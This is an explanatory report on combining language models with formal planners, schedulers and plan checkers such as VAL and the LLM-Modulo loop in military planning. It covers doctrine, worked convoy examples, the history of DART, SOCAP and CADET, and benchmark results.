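# Pairing language models with planners and plan checkers in military planning

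## What a military plan contains and what software can check in it

In military planning, a headquarters turns a mission from a higher commander into orders for the units below it. The commander's staff of officers and soldiers does most of this work in text, maps and tables. A language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of writing and produces new text one fragment at a time. It can now draft much of a plan's text in minutes, but a draft that reads well can still send a heavy vehicle over a weak bridge or put two units on one road at the same hour. One response is to pair the model with conventional software that computes part of the plan or checks the finished draft against stated limits of time, weight, fuel and sequence.

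Governments are already looking for this kind of automation. *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning* (Schroder, Raskin and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2024 the US government invited small firms to propose ways to automate the development of courses of action, one step of battalion planning. A course of action is one candidate way to carry out a mission, described in enough detail to compare it with others. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) attributes the demand to faster manoeuvre and longer-range sensors and weapons, which enlarge the area a staff has to plan for. It adds that secrecy makes it hard to judge how mature the existing systems are.

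### From mission to order

The US Army plans using the military decision-making process, which *Military Decision-Making Process* (Kuczynski, 2023) describes as a systematic way for commanders and staffs to apply doctrine (official guidance on how forces operate) and critical thinking to a problem. The Army sets out the details in Field Manual 5-0. Joint Publication 5-0 is the counterpart for operations that combine several services, and *Joint Publications Planning Series* (Joint Chiefs of Staff) calls it the keystone document for joint planning. The steps in the two documents differ more in wording than in substance. In both, a staff receives a mission, analyses it, develops courses of action, analyses and compares them, obtains the commander's approval for one, and writes the order.

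In mission analysis, the staff reads the higher headquarters' order and lists the tasks it states or implies. It also lists the limits on what the force may do, the troops, vehicles and supplies available, and the assumptions it must make where facts are missing. Meanwhile, intelligence officers estimate what the enemy is likely to do. Park and his co-authors warn that a poor estimate can produce manoeuvre plans that miss their objectives.

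Course-of-action development produces a few options, each with a sketch, a short narrative and an allocation of units to tasks. The staff then war-games each option. Someone plays the enemy, and the group talks through or simulates each move, reaction and counter-move, noting where the option runs short of time or supplies. Afterward, the staff compares the options against the commander's criteria, and the commander picks one, often with changes.

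In US practice, the order has five paragraphs: situation, mission, execution, sustainment, and command and signal. Separate annexes give the details of intelligence, fires (artillery and other strikes), engineering and supply, and a different section of the staff usually writes each one. A synchronization matrix, in effect a timetable, shows what each unit does at each hour.

Conventional software can check more in a plan's annexes and timetable than in its other parts. A timetable contains start times, durations and named units, a supply annex contains tonnages, and a movement table contains routes. A program can compare these entries with one another and with known limits. It can do much less with a commander's explanation of an attack's purpose.

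These documents all change often. The U.S. Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III*, a January 2026 article on how division staffs plan in large-scale combat, treats any plan or order as "an interim product" open to revision. Divisions issue daily fragmentary orders, short orders that turn newly approved plans into instructions. If a new order moves even one unit to another road, someone has to check the plan again, so a check that takes seconds has an advantage over one that needs a roomful of officers.

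### Doctrine's tests for a course of action

A course of action must pass five tests before it can become the plan. The definitions below follow the Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process*, and Army and joint doctrine use nearly the same tests.

- Suitable ("adequate" in joint doctrine): it accomplishes the task and serves its purpose.
- Feasible: the force can accomplish the mission with the time, space and resources available.
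- Acceptable: the result is worth the cost.
- Distinguishable: it differs from the other courses of action on offer.
- Complete: it addresses all the tasks.

Software is best suited to checking feasibility, because time, space and resources are expressed as numbers. A program can add up driving times exactly, but whether a company can take a hill by noon also depends on the enemy, which that calculation leaves out. Software can likewise check only part of a plan's completeness. It can confirm that every listed task has a unit, a place and a time, but it cannot detect from the list alone that planners missed a task during mission analysis.

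To check suitability, a program can test whether the plan ends in the situation that the staff wrote down as the goal, but deciding whether that situation serves the higher commander's purpose takes reading and judgement. Counting the units and routes that two options share gives a rough measure of how distinguishable they are, though two plans can differ in many small details and still rest on the same idea. To help assess acceptability, software can estimate the fuel and hours a plan would require and perhaps the losses, but it has no basis of its own for deciding what the objective is worth.

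The Marine Corps University's *COA War Game*, a narrated training module, separates these five tests from a second set of criteria that the commander chooses. Its examples include speed, risk, a limit on casualties, logistical supportability and political considerations. Some of these can be partly measured, but the commander decides how much speed should count against casualties. The Joint Chiefs describe doctrine as a whole as official advice and say the commander's judgement is superior to it "in all situations". A program's verdict is also advice, but staff need to know which kind of limit a plan has broken, because a commander can waive a rule about drivers' rest but not the strength of a bridge.

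### The convoy problem as a formal model

A small invented problem illustrates the software terms. Convoys A, B and C must reach a depot within 150 minutes. One bridge leads to the depot, and only one convoy can cross at a time. Each crossing takes 40 minutes, and the bridge can carry vehicles of up to 40 tonnes. Convoy C has 45-tonne vehicles, but it can take a 120-minute detour instead. The problem ignores all other travel time.

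In a valid plan, A and B cross the bridge one after the other and C takes the detour. If A and C set off at minute 0 and B enters the bridge at minute 40, then A arrives at minute 40, B at minute 80 and C at minute 120, which is 30 minutes before the deadline.

Before a program can work on this, a person or another program has to write a formal model, which is a machine-readable statement of the objects, facts, actions, limits and goal. Engineers often write such models in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A state describes the situation at one moment. In the initial state, all three convoys are at the start and the bridge is free. An action is a change that the model permits, such as a crossing. Its preconditions are the facts that must hold for the action to take place (the convoy is at the start, the bridge is free, no vehicle exceeds 40 tonnes), and its effects are the facts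 that it makes true or false (the convoy is now at the depot and no longer at the start). The goal is the condition the plan must bring about, here all three convoys at the depot by minute 150.

In the simplest version of the theory a state *s* is just the set of facts that are true. Each action *a* has a set of preconditions pre(*a*), a set of facts that it adds, add(*a*), and a set that it deletes, del(*a*). The action can take place in *s* only if *s* contains everything in pre(*a*), and the state after it is

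(*s* − del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*).

A plan is valid if every action can take place in the state left by the previous action and the final state satisfies the goal. Checking time and weight also requires numbers. If t(A) and t(B) are the minutes at which convoys A and B enter the bridge, the rule of one convoy at a time becomes t(A) + 40 ≤ t(B) or t(B) + 40 ≤ t(A). For the load rule and the deadline, the software compares the weight of each convoy's heaviest vehicle with 40 tonnes and each arrival time with minute 150.

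### Planners, schedulers and checkers

Three kinds of program work on such a model. A planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the stated situation to the stated goal. In the convoy model, it has to find that C should take the detour. (This report calls a person who plans in a headquarters a "staff planner".) A scheduler assigns times and resources to tasks that someone has already chosen. For the convoys, it would start with A and B assigned to the bridge and C to the detour, and work out the departure times. A checker tests a finished plan against the stated rules and accepts or rejects it. It steps through the plan from the initial state, testing each action's preconditions and updating the state as it goes.

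The table shows five drafts of the convoy plan and the result a checker would return for each. A language model could write all five in equally confident prose.

| Draft | Last arrival | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A and B cross in turn; C takes the detour at minute 0 | minute 120 | accepted |
| A, B and C cross in turn | minute 120 | rejected: 45 tonnes on a 40-tonne bridge |
| A and B cross together; C takes the detour at minute 0 | minute 120 | rejected: two convoys on the bridge |
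| A and B cross in turn; C takes the detour after B has crossed | minute 200 | rejected: 50 minutes late |
| A and B cross in turn; the draft does not mention C | minute 80 | rejected: C never reaches the depot |

A staff officer who checked only the finishing time would accept the first three drafts and prefer the third. The fourth draft has the right routes, but the word "after" makes it wrong. A rejection is more useful when it names the broken rule, because whoever repairs the draft then knows where to look.

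Acceptance shows only that a plan satisfies the rules in the model. The deadline rule would accept a plan in which C leaves at minute 30 and arrives exactly at minute 150, with no spare time for a breakdown. In the Army article on division planning, the measure of a good plan is how well it helps a force act when something unforeseen happens. A program can compute spare time, which is one part of that quality, but only if someone has included it in the rules.

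### What "sound" and "complete" promise

A checker is sound if it never accepts a plan that breaks the rules in its formal model. This guarantee is strong because it holds for every plan, however long or persuasive, but it covers only those rules and doesn't prevent false rejections. A program that rejected everything would be sound but useless, so it also matters whether the checks reject good plans or faithful formal models.

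The larger restriction is that a checker tests a plan only against its formal model. If someone enters the bridge's limit as 50 tonnes instead of 40, a sound checker will accept the plan that sends C across, even though C is too heavy for the real bridge. This is a false pass, meaning a wrong plan or formal model that gets through the checks. Preventing false passes depends on a faithful translation, meaning a formal model that matches the meaning of the original text and not merely one that a planner can solve.

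A planner is complete if it finds a plan whenever the formal model allows one. In the stricter usage, it must also report when none exists. (Doctrine uses "complete" differently, to mean that a course of action addresses all the tasks.) A report that no plan exists can be as useful to a staff as a plan. If the depot needed all three convoys within 110 minutes, a planner that is complete in the stricter sense would establish that this is impossible, because convoy C can get there only by a 120-minute detour. The staff would then know to ask for more time or a different bridge. When a language model fails to produce a working plan, nobody can tell whether the mission is impossible or the model missed the answer.

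In practice, completeness takes a lot of computation. A model with *n* yes-or-no facts has up to 2ⁿ states, which is more than a billion for 30 facts. Planners estimate the remaining distance to the goal to avoid visiting most of these states, and some give up completeness for speed. A checker does far less work because it follows only one plan, so checking ten actions takes ten steps.

### Unverified chains

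Each stage of planning takes its inputs from the stage before. An unverified chain is a series of dependent planning steps with no independent check between them. Suppose a language model extracts the convoy data from a long order and misreads the weight of convoy C's vehicles as 35 tonnes. It then drafts a course of action that sends all three convoys over the bridge, a timetable in which C crosses from minute 80 to minute 120, and a supply annex that has fuel waiting for C at the depot. The documents are consistent and the convoys meet the deadline, but all the documents depend on the misread weight. A longer chain has more steps at which such an error can occur.

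The source of a check's facts matters as much as its place in the process. A checker that tests the timetable against the extracted weights would accept it, because it would rely on the same mistaken figure of 35 tonnes. Comparing those weights with the unit's vehicle records would catch the mistake. The chains are harder to break up when time is short. Park and colleagues note that staffs under time pressure may run phases of an operation at once that they would normally take in order, so people build on work that others have not finished, let alone checked.

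Staffs working without a language model also produce unverified chains. Pitts (2025), in *Planning*, recalls watching an airborne infantry battalion prepare a night attack into an urban area during an exercise at Hohenfels, Germany. The plan sent four companies to the objective along the same route, but nobody had decided the order in which they would march. This was still unresolved at the rehearsal, when a company commander asked about it and the battalion's senior officers improvised a sequence.

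This is the bridge problem with companies instead of convoys. A checker could have found it if someone had specified in a formal model that the companies could not all use the route at once. One recollection doesn't show how often staffs make such mistakes, but Kuczynski reports that the Army's training centres had observed enough negative trends in staff planning to prompt a new handbook. In Pitts's case, the rehearsal served as the independent check and caught the problem, but only after the staff had finished the plan.

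## The planners, schedulers and logistics software that armed forces already had

Armed forces had software for testing plans, and prototypes for writing them, decades before language models could draft plans. Much of the US work came out of the ARPA-Rome Planning Initiative. The Pentagon's research agency (called ARPA or DARPA at different times) and the Air Force's Rome Laboratory ran it to bring researchers together with military staffs. Tate (1996), in *Smart Planning*, puts its funding at about $66 million over three phases between 1989 and 1998. The initiative's first product, which tested transport plans that people had already written, went into use within months, but software that wrote the plans itself was much harder to bring into use.

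### Deployment data and the transport check

Before a US force goes overseas, staff planners compile its time-phased force and deployment data, or TPFDD. This is a long list of what has to move, from where to where, by which kind of transport and by what date. According to Skidmore, in *Crisis Action Planning and Replanning using SIPE-2*, it covers the major combat units, the units that support them and their resupply. A medium-sized list has about 7,000 entries. Here are three invented ones, much simplified:

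| What moves | Cargo | Transport | Ready | Needed in theatre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infantry battalion | 600 tonnes | air | day 0 | day 6 |
| Field hospital | 400 tonnes | air | day 0 | day 6 |
| Tank battalion | 5,000 tonnes | sea | day 2 | day 25 |

Suppose ten aircraft each carry 40 tonnes and take three days for a round trip. Each can deliver two loads in six days, so the fleet can deliver 10 × 2 × 40 = 800 tonnes. The infantry and the hospital together need 1,000 tonnes by day 6, so at least 200 tonnes will be late whatever order the loads go in. The tank battalion sails on day 2 and arrives on day 22. If the Suez Canal closes and the longer route adds ten days, it arrives on day 32, a week late. Each entry looks reasonable by itself, and the problems appear only when someone checks the whole list against the available ships and aircraft.

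Transport-feasibility software makes that comparison for thousands of entries. *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description* (Berliner, Thacker and McCormack, 1992) describes one such program. DART took in the deployment list, the numbers, types and capacities of aircraft and ships, the ports, and the expected status of the Suez and Panama canals. A user could begin with a graph of total demand against total capacity, much like the 800-tonne sum above. For more detail, DART ran one of two transport models, which applied the ships, aircraft and ports to the listed movements and returned graphs and reports of what would arrive when. The user then changed the list and ran the model again. DART was therefore close to a plan checker with an editor attached, since people decided what to send and the program tested whether it could get there on time.

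DARPA had conceived DART as a testbed for new ideas, but it became a working tool during the build-up to the 1991 Gulf War because US Transportation Command (USTRANSCOM), which moves American forces around the world, needed something quickly. Developers worked through the autumn of 1990, and the command used the result that winter. Berliner and colleagues, who helped develop DART, write that with the older systems, days often passed between running a simulation and acting on its results, and revising a deployment list could take longer than the crisis it was for. They put DART's turnaround in minutes. The same document sets targets for staff using DART to refine a 7,000-entry list within six hours and analyse three courses of action within two hours.

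Tate reports a more famous figure, the US Department of Commerce's claim that DART's use in the Gulf War paid back 30 years of government spending on AI research. He doesn't give the calculation, so the claim is better evidence of DART's reputation than of how much money it saved.

The same war produced a large scheduling problem. *Scheduling the Operation Desert Storm Airlift* describes an airlift of more than 100 missions a day. A typical mission visited seven or more airfields, and each mission needed an aircraft, crews and support. The Military Airlift Command and Oak Ridge National Laboratory built a system called ADANS to help schedule the missions, and had a first set of tools ready within three months. Others had already decided what had to reach the Gulf, so ADANS dealt only with scheduling.

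DART could also pass its deployment lists to the Joint Flow and Analysis System for Transportation (JFAST), which tests whether forces can get from their starting points to the theatre of war. *Integrating the Joint Operations Feasibility Tool with JFAST* describes JFAST as the more detailed of the two tools. USTRANSCOM's *Total Transportation Feasibility Model*, a project summary, proposed adding strategic air refuelling to JFAST and called the addition "overdue". Without that addition, JFAST could pass a deployment that needed more tanker aircraft than the Air Force could supply, however carefully the deployment list was compiled.

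### SIPE-2 and O-Plan

DART needed a list as input. Skidmore, writing at Rome Laboratory after the Gulf War, observed that regional commanders' staffs still built their plans by hand and that the military had no automated planner in operational use. SRI International, a research institute in California, tried to provide one with the System for Operations Crisis Action Planning (SOCAP), which combined SRI's general-purpose planner, SIPE-2, with a formal model of military operations and a map display.

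SOCAP's designers expected military databases to supply the enemy threats, the terrain, the forces available and the transport. The user added the goals, assumptions (that a third country would stay out, for instance) and limits such as a ceiling on troops in the country. SIPE-2 then planned hierarchically, which means that it began with a broad goal and replaced it, level by level, with more specific ones until only actions remained. In the demonstration scenario the broad goal was to protect a country's territory from hostile neighbours, and planning went through four levels:

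1. Choose a type of mission, such as deterrence or a show of force.
2. Create a separate goal for each enemy threat in the database.
3. Choose an operation and a friendly unit to meet each threat, and require the unit to reach the right place in time.
4. Add the movements that get it there.

After each level, the program checked the plan for consistency, so it caught some conflicts before filling in the details. The user could make any of the choices or leave them all to the program. In *SOCAP*, Desimone reports that finished plans contained 100 to 200 actions. To produce them, SOCAP needed a formal model with 50 to 100 action descriptions, about 1,200 facts, and 200 to 250 classes and objects, each with 15 to 20 properties.

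In early 1992 SRI demonstrated SOCAP connected to DART at US Central Command and the Pentagon. *Decision Support for Transportation Planning in Joint COA Development* (Bienkowski 1996) describes how SOCAP produced a dated list of the major combat forces, a second program added the supporting units and their transport needs, and DART tested whether everything could arrive on time. When it could not, the demonstrators showed how to fix the problem by changing SOCAP's plan rather than adjusting single movements in the list, as earlier users of DART would have done. Some recent designs still propose, test and revise plans in this way, but use a language model in place of SOCAP.

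The evidence for SOCAP is thin. Bienkowski writes that the demonstrations showed that the approach was feasible but not that it was operationally effective, and according to Desimone, SRI had tried it on one scenario, from a military staff college. SIPE-2 did not represent how long actions take, so it could report that two operations were competing for a unit when they would have used it at different times. SRI later fixed this by attaching a program that reasons about time. It did not fix a second problem, which was that SOCAP sent a separate unit against each small enemy force even when several were close together and one larger unit might have dealt with them all. SIPE-2 also treated every constraint as absolute, so if no plan met them all, it could not drop the least important one, even if the commander was free to waive it.

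More broadly, critics argued that staffs don't devise operations by working down through levels of detail, and that a model like SIPE-2's cannot express principles such as unity of force. Bienkowski answers that they overlook SOCAP's most promising uses, which are preparing complicated input for feasibility tools, trying out changes and working through tedious detail. The reply is reasonable, but it concedes part of the objection, because it makes SOCAP chiefly an aid to people who already have a plan in mind.

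The University of Edinburgh's O-Plan was another hierarchical planner. It took in a task and a library of action descriptions, expanded the task into a network of activities ordered only where necessary, and kept a list of the problems it still had to resolve. *Application of O-Plan to Logistics Planning* comes from the same ARPA-Rome programme. The Edinburgh group later built a prototype aid for small Army units fighting in towns.

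### CADET and the detailed timetable

SOCAP worked at the level of a regional command, while CADET, the Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool, was for brigades and divisions. The Army and DARPA funded CADET from the late 1990s. It took over the work of turning a commander's sketch and short statement of a course of action into a detailed timetable and war-gaming it against the enemy. This work typically takes three or four officers two to eight hours, according to *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016).

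CADET took a digital version of the sketch and statement, with 2 to 20 high-level tasks, 5 to 50 units, a network of usable routes and some timing rules. It expanded the tasks in steps of 10 to 20 activities. At each step it assigned units, routes and times to the new activities and estimated losses and supplies, and the next step started from those results. The developers mixed these calculations because each affects the others. For example, a detour to avoid detection changes a unit's arrival time, and a unit that reaches a crossroads a few minutes after the enemy has a different job from one that gets there first.

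The timing calculation gives each activity a window of possible start times, then narrows it. In one of the developers' examples, a unit must begin to seize an objective 30 to 120 minutes before it begins to secure it. Suppose, with invented windows, that seizing can start between minutes 60 and 180 and securing between minutes 0 and 150. The rule allows securing to start between minutes 60 + 30 = 90 and 180 + 120 = 300, so its window shrinks to minutes 90 to 150. Seizing must then start no later than minute 150 − 30 = 120, so its window shrinks to minutes 60 to 120. If any window has no times left, no timetable can satisfy the rules.

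For each friendly action, CADET's rules could also add a likely enemy reaction and a friendly counteraction, but they went no further. For example, if one friendly unit had to pass through another's defensive line within range of enemy guns, CADET added an enemy artillery strike on the passing unit, followed by friendly tasks to find the guns and fire back. It did not compare alternative enemy moves. Kott and colleagues acknowledge that when the rules choose a reaction that an intelligent enemy would avoid, much of the plan built on it is wrong.

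Fuel and supply estimates rest on simpler arithmetic. A basic fuel formula is

*fuel* = *number of vehicles* × *hours running* × *fuel per vehicle per hour*.

If convoy C from the bridge problem has 20 vehicles that each burn 60 litres an hour, its two-hour detour takes 20 × 2 × 60 = 2,400 litres. CADET tracked consumption through the whole plan, and one sample output shows a unit's fuel falling from 87 to 73 per cent. Even when the arithmetic is correct, the total will be wrong if the hourly rate is wrong. If soft ground raises consumption to 80 litres an hour per vehicle, convoy C needs 3,200 litres, which is 800 more than the supply annex provides, even though the annex passed the check.

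CADET produced a timetable of up to 500 actions in about 20 seconds on a laptop, with no guarantee that it would obey every limit. When CADET ran into a conflict, it usually finished the plan and highlighted the violation for the staff to deal with. Its developers had found that officers often knew a way round the problem or were willing to accept the risk, and preferred to decide with the whole plan in front of them. For speed and simplicity, the developers also gave up the provable guarantees of planners that search a full formal model.

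### How the Army and the developers tested CADET

Kott and colleagues compared timetables produced with CADET with those that human staffs had made for five brigade attacks taken from Army exercises. A retired officer edited the CADET timetables, changing or deleting no more than 2 to 3 per cent of the entries. The researchers disguised some human timetables as computer products and some computer ones as human. Nine judges, nearly all of them serving officers, graded four packages each without knowing who or what had made them. On a scale where 5 meant typical Army quality, CADET's timetables averaged 4.2 and the human ones 4.4. The CADET timetables took about 0.4 person-hours each, against an estimated 16 for a staff.

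The developers conclude that CADET works far faster with no loss of quality. The time saving is large enough to hold even if the figures are somewhat off. The 16 hours is an estimate from people who had seen similar exercises, and the 0.4 hours excludes the time needed to enter the sketch and statement. The evidence on quality is weaker. Nine judges graded four packages each, and the 36 grades varied so widely (the standard deviation was about 2.0) that the comparison could easily have missed a real difference of a whole grade. The judges also saw only documents, so they could not test whether a timetable that looked feasible would work in practice.

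An Army laboratory at Fort Leavenworth had already tried CADET as part of a larger set of tools. *AI on the Battlefield* (Rasch, Kott and Forbus, 2002) reports that eight officers trained for about four hours, then four planned by hand while the other four used the software. The next day the groups swapped roles on a similar scenario. The two methods led to similar estimates of losses and mission time, and the computer-aided process looked likely to save several hours. Rasch and colleagues claim no statistical validity for such a small trial.

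The officers changed only 10 to 15 per cent of the entries in the computer's timetable, which Rasch and colleagues take as a sign that they agreed with the rest. But the officers had difficulty understanding the timetable, because it was large and they had not worked it out themselves, so they may not have properly checked some of the entries they left alone. Kott and colleagues noticed something similar with CADET, which let users stop and inspect the plan after each small expansion. Users did so only a few times before they came to trust the software and let it run to the end.

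### Why these systems spread slowly

Unlike SOCAP and CADET, DART could be used without first writing a model of the mission, because its main input, the deployment list, already existed as records in a military database. A planner needs far more information than a deployment list. When Wilkins (1990) introduced new applications of his planner SIPE-2 in *Can AI Planners Solve Practical Problems?*, he wrote that he knew of no earlier planning system that had significantly affected a problem of practical importance.

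Part of the work of setting up a planner is encoding general knowledge of how a force operates, such as what a river crossing requires, what it changes and how long it takes. In PDDL this goes into a domain file. For CADET, the rules for breaking a task into smaller ones took the most work to write and maintain. Many of them depended on where units were in relation to the terrain and to one another, and had to be programmed. Tactics also change during a war, so the developers wanted officers to be able to update the rules in the field. Their editing tool let a non-programmer enter perhaps most kinds of activity, but not all. Desimone recalls that most of the staff planners who saw SRI's SOCAP also asked how they could update its action descriptions or write new ones. He told them that this would take extensive software support, because someone has to make sure that each description is correct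 and doesn't disrupt the existing ones.

The rest of the work has to be repeated for every mission. The current situation and the goal, which PDDL puts in a problem file, must be transferred into the software from the staff's prose, sketches and slides. As Rasch and colleagues point out, a slide is electronic but "lacks semantic content", so a program can read its shapes and words but not the units and tasks they represent. In their trial, entering the course of action in digital form may have taken as long as doing the same step by hand, and hours were saved only later, when CADET could work from that input.

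Besides the obstacles of money and labour, Skidmore blames the planners' complexity and slowness, and military users' wish to run their own campaigns without direction from a computer. Faster hardware has helped with speed, but the users' objection applies to any software that proposes a plan.

Developers now hope that a language model can do much of the translation. It can read an order in ordinary English and write out the units, places, times and goal for each new mission, and it can draft the action descriptions that SRI's and CADET's experts wrote by hand. How accurately it does either has to be measured. The staff will still need to do the checking that Desimone described, and they may have more of it, because a model can produce new action descriptions in seconds and each one has to be tested against the old ones.

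## Letting the model draft and a checker accept or reject

The simplest way to combine a language model with conventional planning software is to have the model write the whole plan and have a checker test it. Someone still has to supply a formal model of the rules, but the software no longer has to search for a plan. Almost all the evidence on how well this works comes from puzzles, holiday itineraries and calendars, not military plans.

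### How VAL steps through a plan

Howey, Long and Fox (2004) describe VAL, the standard checker for plans in PDDL. They wrote it for an international planning competition, where it tested several thousand plans. VAL takes the domain file, the problem file and the plan, follows the plan action by action from the initial state, and checks whether the final state meets the goal.

VAL splits an action that takes time into a start and an end, and treats each as an instantaneous action with its own preconditions and effects. The formal model can also include an invariant, a condition that must hold for the action's whole duration. Suppose a bridge crossing has the invariant "the bridge is open to traffic", and the plan also has engineers close the bridge at minute 60. If Convoy B starts crossing at minute 40 and is still on the bridge at minute 60, its crossing fails the check even though the bridge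 was open when it started.

Here is the same procedure worked by hand on a faulty draft of the convoy plan that sends A, B and C over the bridge in turn.

| Minute | Event | What the checker tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A enters the bridge | A is at the start; the bridge is free; no vehicle exceeds 40 tonnes | passes; the bridge is now occupied |
| 40 | A reaches the depot; a moment later B enters | the same three conditions for B | passes |
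| 80 | B reaches the depot; a moment later C enters | the same three conditions for C | fails: 45 tonnes against a limit of 40 |

The draft fails on weight even though C would have met the deadline.

The table has B entering a "moment later" because, at exactly minute 40, B would need the bridge to be free at the same instant that A's arrival frees it. PDDL's timing rules don't let two simultaneous changes depend on each other like this, so VAL would reject the handover unless the draft left a tiny gap. No officer would call a draft without that gap wrong, so whoever connects a language model to VAL has to allow for false rejections caused purely by the notation.

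VAL can also give advice on a failed plan. For a failed comparison like the one at minute 80, the advice is to make the comparison true, and it includes the current values (here 45 and 40). Where a precondition has several parts, the advice comes as nested lists. In some lists every item must be satisfied, and in others one is enough. The advice leaves out the detour because, as Howey and colleagues explain, it covers the conditions that the plan has to achieve and not the actions that would achieve them. They meant it for people who plan by hand, read the advice, change the plan and run VAL again. They were using it this way on operations for the Beagle 2 Mars lander. In the newer designs, a language model does this work instead of a person.

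Some quantities change continuously, so VAL must also check them between actions. For example, a fuel store might hold *t*² − 6*t* + 10 thousand litres after *t* hours, as trucks draw it down and a pipeline refills it. It holds 10,000 litres at the start and again after six hours. If it must always hold at least 2,000 litres, the plan violates that limit between hours 2 and 4, when the level falls as low as 1,000. A checker that tested only the start and end would miss this, so VAL calculates when the level crosses the limit.

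By 2004 VAL could do this for polynomials and certain exponential functions. *Expressive Power of PDDL+* proves that for PDDL+, an extension of the language that includes events, the general problem of validating a plan is undecidable, so no program can give the right answer for every plan. This problem does not arise for timetables with fixed durations, weights and capacities.

### The LLM-Modulo loop

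A checker by itself can only reject a bad plan. *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposes a design called LLM-Modulo, in which each rejection leads to another attempt. The paper argues that language models cannot plan by themselves but are good at guessing plausible plans, and that external checkers should determine which guesses to keep.

1. A prompt gives the language model the task, the relevant facts and usually an example of the required format.
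2. The language model writes a draft.
3. A conversion step puts the draft into the form that each checker reads. A language model can do this too, and a simple program can test the format.
4. A bank of checkers tests the converted draft, each for its own kind of fault.
5. If a checker rejects the draft, a controller program merges the reasons into a new prompt, and the language model writes another draft.
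6. The loop stops when every checker of hard rules accepts, or when it reaches a retry limit and reports failure.

On the convoy problem, the first draft might send all three convoys over the bridge, and the load checker would reject it and report the two weights. The second might send C by the detour after B has crossed, and the deadline checker would reject it as 50 minutes late. A third draft, in which C leaves at minute 0, would pass. The feedback can be as simple as "try again", or it can describe one fault or every fault. A checker built on a partial planner could also suggest a replacement for the faulty part.

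The checks are either hard or soft. Hard checks test correctness, meaning whether preconditions hold, the timeline works and the resources suffice. Soft checks cover things like style, clarity and how well the plan fits someone's preferences. Kambhampati and colleagues let a language model do the soft checks but not the hard ones, because the loop's guarantee comes entirely from the hard checks.

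This division doesn't quite fit military rules, some of which a commander may waive. If the limit on drivers' hours is a hard check, the loop will discard every plan that exceeds it, including any the commander would have accepted. If it is a soft check, the plan can go forward with a warning, which is closer to what CADET did when it finished a timetable and highlighted the conflicts. Somebody therefore has to decide which rules are hard and which are soft before the loop runs, and that is partly a question of command authority.

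The design keeps people out of the loop of drafting and checking. Experts help write the rules once for each kind of problem, and users clarify the task once for each new problem. One reason for keeping them out of the loop is the time it would take to read, say, fifteen drafts. The other is that a person who keeps prompting the model until the answer is right may be supplying the answer. Psychologists call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its questioner.

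Kambhampati and colleagues concede that where a conventional planner can solve the problem, it may use orders of magnitude less computing than the loop of model and checker. They argue for the loop on problems that nobody has managed to put into one formal model. Separate checkers are easier to combine than separate planners, and each can use its own notation. They compare this with NASA mission planning, where specialists and programs can at best certify that a plan raises no objection from their own point of view. A military staff works in a similar way. The engineers can vouch for the bridge and the logisticians for the fuel, but neither section can vouch for the whole plan.

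### What acceptance guarantees

Suppose that there are *n* hard checkers, and that checker *i* is sound for a set of rules *R*ᵢ. The loop releases a plan only if all of them accept it, so every released plan satisfies

*R*₁ ∧ *R*₂ ∧ … ∧ *R*ₙ,

that is, all the rules at once. It makes no difference how good the language model is or how anyone worded the prompt. A weak language model will need more attempts, but it cannot get a rule-breaking plan past a sound checker.

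The guarantee doesn't mean that the model will produce a valid plan. If each draft had the same independent chance *p* of being valid, the chance of at least one valid draft in *k* rounds would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Over ten rounds, that is about 65 per cent when *p* is 0.1 and about 10 per cent when *p* is 0.01. If the language model can't come up with the right idea, more rounds won't help. Failure after ten rounds also doesn't show that the mission is impossible, though a complete planner's report that no plan exists could.

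The guarantee also does not cover rules that nobody has written down. Less obviously, it applies only to the converted draft, not to the original prose. If the draft says that C leaves after B has crossed, but the conversion records C as leaving at minute 0, the checkers will accept a plan that differs from the draft. The simplest remedy is to produce the order from the version that passed, so that the units receive exactly what the checkers tested.

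### Scores with and without checkers

The first results came from Blocks World, a set of puzzles in which a robot arm moves one block at a time to build given stacks. Kambhampati and colleagues report that when VAL explained why it rejected a plan, the language model solved 82 per cent of these problems within 15 rounds, and 70 per cent of a set of logistics problems. It solved only about 10 per cent in Mystery Blocks World, which disguises the names of the objects and actions. The disguise doesn't affect a planner, since the structure of the problem is the same, but the language model could no longer guess well and gave the checker few valid plans to accept.

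Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues tested the loop more widely in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024). They used 180 requests from TravelPlanner for itineraries with budgets, room rules and other limits. They also used a second benchmark, Natural Plan, with 1,600 problems about planning trips through three to ten cities, 1,000 about meeting friends around a city, and 1,000 about finding a free slot in several people's calendars. They allowed up to ten rounds. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with a single prompt, then with the loop.

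| Task | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner | 2.8 → 15.0 | 8.3 → 23.9 | 4.4 → 25.0 |
| Trip Planning | 6.2 → 12.1 | 3.4 → 40.0 | 39.4 → 47.0 |
| Meeting Planning | 32.8 → 51.9 | 49.1 → 59.8 | 57.1 → 69.5 |
| Calendar Scheduling | 36.9 → 61.6 | 56.1 → 83.3 | 72.9 → 88.8 |

Every score rose, but on TravelPlanner the loop still failed at least three times in four. On the 200 hardest trips, those with ten cities, GPT-4o's correct answers rose from 0 to 6 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 8 to 15.

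The gains are also much smaller than independent attempts would give. GPT-4o-mini solved 36.9 per cent of the calendar problems at the first prompt. If every problem had that same chance in every round, ten rounds would solve about 99 per cent of them, and the real figure was 61.6. Some problems must have been far harder for it than others, and it probably made similar mistakes again and again. Two of the variations that Gundawar and colleagues tried support this reading:

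- When they asked GPT-4o-mini for several schedules in each round instead of one, its calendar score after ten rounds rose to 87.4 per cent, at the price of many more drafts.
- When they deleted from the TravelPlanner prompt any accommodation that a checker had already ruled out, GPT-4o's score rose from 21.1 to 36.1 per cent. GPT-4o-mini's hardly moved.

In the convoy example, the equivalent deletion would remove the bridge from C's list of routes after the first rejection, so that the language model can't propose it again.

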